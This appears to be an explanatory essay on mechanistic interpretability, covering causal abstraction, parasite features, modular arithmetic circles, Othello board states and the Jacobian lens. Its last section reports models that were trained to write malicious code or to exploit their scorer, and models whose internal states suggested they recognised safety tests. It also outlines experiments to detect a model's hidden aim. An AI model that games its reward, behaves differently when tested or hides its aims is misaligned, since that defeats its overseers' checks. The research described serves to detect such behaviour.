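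Sutter and colleagues also tested what such maps can learn in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. A nonlinear map matched this algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random, and also matched it to small trained models that could not do the task.

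These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. But the search failed for an algorithm in the object-pair network whose only variable was the identity of the first object. It scored about 50% even with a nonlinear map. The researchers suspect their map was not powerful enough. The theorem guarantees a map exists, but gradient descent may not find it.

Several algorithms may also match a network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether an explanation of this kind is unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can also exist between the same network and the same algorithm. So even a perfect match doesn't show that the researcher has found the only description, or the best one.

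### Simpler maps and new inputs

Sutter and colleagues suggest testing the map on new kinds of input. In the name task, the nonlinear map had low accuracy on people who had not appeared in training. It had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for their order.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which Geiger co-wrote, accepts that, with no limit on the map, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense. Its reply centres on generalisation, meaning that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tested yet. For example, if a child judges whether two shapes or two faces match by comparing them, the same algorithm predicts success with arrows, while a table fitted to shapes and faces predicts nothing about them. The paper cites work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found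 with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

Another response is to allow only simple maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with a language model of 410 million parameters, a powerful nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map began to score well only at about step 3,000, as the model learned the task. This suggests that the linear map depended more on what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this inference intuitive but could not justify it formally, and the linear map's score sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy.

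Searching only with linear maps could also miss real variables. Small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence can store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. But Geiger and his co-authors knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored such a variable nonlinearly. That makes linear maps a reasonable place to start, though it doesn't prove that a linear match is genuine.

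*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear match can fail. Its example is a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The false hypothesis is that "man" requires a singular verb and "woman" a plural one. Suppose one unit has an activation of −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", but no outgoing connections. A second unit has an activation of −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and the model writes "are" if this activation is above zero.

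"The man" gives the state (−3, −1), and "the woman" gives (3, −1). The direction (0.71, 0.71) mixes the two units. Copying the value along this direction from "the woman" to "the man" adds 3 to both units and produces (0, 2), so the model writes "are". The subject's gender seems to control the verb, although nothing in the model connects them. The value along the direction differs with gender because of the first unit, but copying it also changes the second unit, which controls the verb. The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature.

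In this example, the swap also sets the gender unit to zero, which never happens in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* is about such abnormal states. Comparing the states after a swap with normal ones can reveal some false matches, but Sutter and Yao's group warn that a parasite feature may also produce states the model reaches on other inputs.

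Their most important case is a variable that a researcher might believe the model uses, the carry in addition. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one from the units column to the tens column. If the model stores the carry as a variable, switching it off should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers could not find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B with a rotation, but they could with a slightly more flexible linear map. When they removed the two dimensions found with that map, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

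The small drop is strong evidence that the model does not depend on those dimensions to carry. It isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers also plotted which states the inputs occupied and which states changed the answer. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer by 10. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned, as one would expect of a variable that the model both sets and uses.

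### Addition on a circle

The best-known example of clean structure that isn't confined to single units comes from modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The network represented each number by its position on several circles. Each circle has a frequency w, and the number a has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) on it.

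To add a and b, the network combines their positions using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c in proportion to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

A 12-hour clock has the same structure. Nine o'clock is at 270° and five o'clock is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock. The score for 2 is 1, but the scores for 1 and 3 are 0.87, so a small error could change the answer. A second circle on which each hour is a step of 150° gives 1 and 3 a score of −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for the correct answer and no more than 1 for any other, so a small error is much less likely to change the answer.

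Nanda and colleagues found these circles by rewriting the network's weights and activations as sums of sines and cosines. Most of the structure was in a handful of frequencies. Removing those frequencies damaged the network's performance, while removing the others did not. Together, these results are evidence both that the representation has this form and that the network uses it.

Researchers who looked only for the sum as a single number, or for a unit that responds when the total passes 113, would have missed this code. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites the experiment as suggestive evidence that a network begins to generalise as an algorithm replaces its memorised answers. The experiment is an unusually favourable case because the task has an exact mathematical solution, the network is small, and the researchers could examine every possible input.

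In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) later found that similar networks can use the same circles but add differently. These networks average the positions of the two numbers instead of combining their angles through multiplication. On the clock, the averages for 9 and 5 and for 8 and 6 both point towards 7, and both pairs add up to 14. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre and gives no direction. A network that uses this method needs other circles to handle such pairs. Finding a clean code for the inputs therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network applies to it.

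### The state of an Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer only on lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal moves. Nonlinear probes recovered which squares were black, white or empty, but linear probes did much worse. Changing the model's internal representation of the board also changed which moves it predicted, so the model used this information.

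Nanda and colleagues soon showed that the linear probes had been looking for the wrong variable. The model represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes read this easily. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then

colour = m·p

where +1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of m and p can compute this product, for the same reason that no weighted sum could accept *wig* and *leg* but reject *weg* and *lig*. Ownership is simple to read, while colour requires a further calculation.

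This case matters for the arbitrary-map objection because it shows that when a simple probe fails, restating the variable can work better than using a more powerful probe. Nanda and colleagues also moved the activations along a single direction to switch a disc from one player's to the other's, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

In 2024, a LessWrong post titled *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reported that the model seemed to calculate the board state with many narrow rules, each applying to particular squares and moves. The model could therefore have a clean variable for who owns a square without having one general rule for setting it. Neither these narrow rules nor the shared structure that the tensor-product probe revealed would make the board less readable.

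### Concepts a model can put into words

Researchers studying a network trained on Othello know to search for the board, but nobody has a complete list of variables to test for in a large language model. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which proposes a way to find one class of these variables. They look for internal states that would make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text.

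Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with a small change to a layer's activations h. It measures how this affects the final layer at the same position in the text and at later ones. Averaging over positions and 1,000 texts gives a matrix J for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The lens multiplies an activation vector by J, then converts the result into word scores the same way the model normally converts its final layer. The highest-scoring words show what the activation tends to make the model output across many contexts. The lens also gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction, and the researchers call the set of states made from a few of these directions the J-space.

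When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" as the model counted. Neither word appeared in the request or the answer. Anthropic adds in its summary of the work that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Several processes can therefore read the same state, as one would expect of a variable.

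Gurnee and colleagues also tested the model without the J-space. It still wrote fluently and grammatically but had difficulty with more complex reasoning. This is evidence that the model uses the J-space for such reasoning, and it also shows that much of the model's processing happens elsewhere. The J-space includes only some of the model's representations, and the researchers describe the lens as capturing it only approximately and incompletely.

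The selection favours simple variables. Suppose raising an activation makes a word 2 units more likely in half of all contexts and 2 units less likely in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens won't detect it, even though the activation affects the word in every context. A concept whose pattern changes with its context, like Smolensky's coffee, may also be hard to detect. Finding many words with stable directions therefore doesn't show that most of the model's knowledge has this form.

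The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to single tokens, the words or parts of words in the model's vocabulary, though the researchers describe possible extensions. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. Because there are more word directions than dimensions, different sets of words can often describe the same activation. The definition of the J-space handles this by allowing only a small number of words in each description, but the researchers say the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary. A set of active words also may not show the role each word plays, which is the question in *A Bag of Concepts?*.

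The method is available outside Anthropic. Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives a small example on an open model and cautions that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues likewise make claims about the representations' function, not about experience.

### Readable concepts and readable goals

AI alignment researchers want to know what a model is trying to do as well as what it says. If the model stored each belief and goal as a separate variable, developers could check them directly. Some researchers expect to be able to recover at least the model's concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different learning systems will arrive at roughly the concepts people use, because those concepts summarise the world efficiently. If so, a trained network should contain something close to the human concept of a tree or a person,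 though the hypothesis doesn't by itself require each concept to be a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence for this expectation. They conclude that a language model has "a small, privileged set of representations" available for reporting, deliberate control and reasoning. The lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. During safety tests, the J-space sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations sometimes made the model behave harmfully in ways it otherwise had not.

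Paulo and Belrose regard the features of a sparse autoencoder as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not as a complete list of what the model uses. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Quintin Pope had also argued against assuming that a network has a separate internal goal that drives its behaviour. In their view, a goal may be a convenient summary of many learned tendencies, in which case a search for the variable that holds it would fail even with perfect tools.

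The two positions are partly compatible. A model could have a stable direction for the concept of deception that it uses to understand novels and police reports, but no variable that records whether it intends to deceive. The appearance of "secretly" shows that the concept is active, but not whether it causes the malicious code or merely describes it.

To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers could train several copies of a model from different starting weights to pursue the same hidden aim. They would look for a variable in one kind of task, such as writing code, then test it in other tasks, such as giving advice or managing files. If the aim is a single clean variable, changing it should alter the model's behaviour in all of these tasks, and the other copies should contain a similar variable. If the aim is a summary of separate tendencies, the change should work only in some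 tasks, and other tasks should need changes of their own.

The researchers would also have to rule out a direction that merely makes any output less harmful, because it could pass this test without representing the aim. Before anyone intervenes, the variable's value should rise and fall with the model's opportunities to pursue the aim. Removing the variable should stop the pursuit but leave the model able to understand requests and write working code. The researchers could also train the model further to change the aim in one task. If the tasks share a variable, the model's behaviour in the others should change too, whereas separate tendencies could stay as they were.
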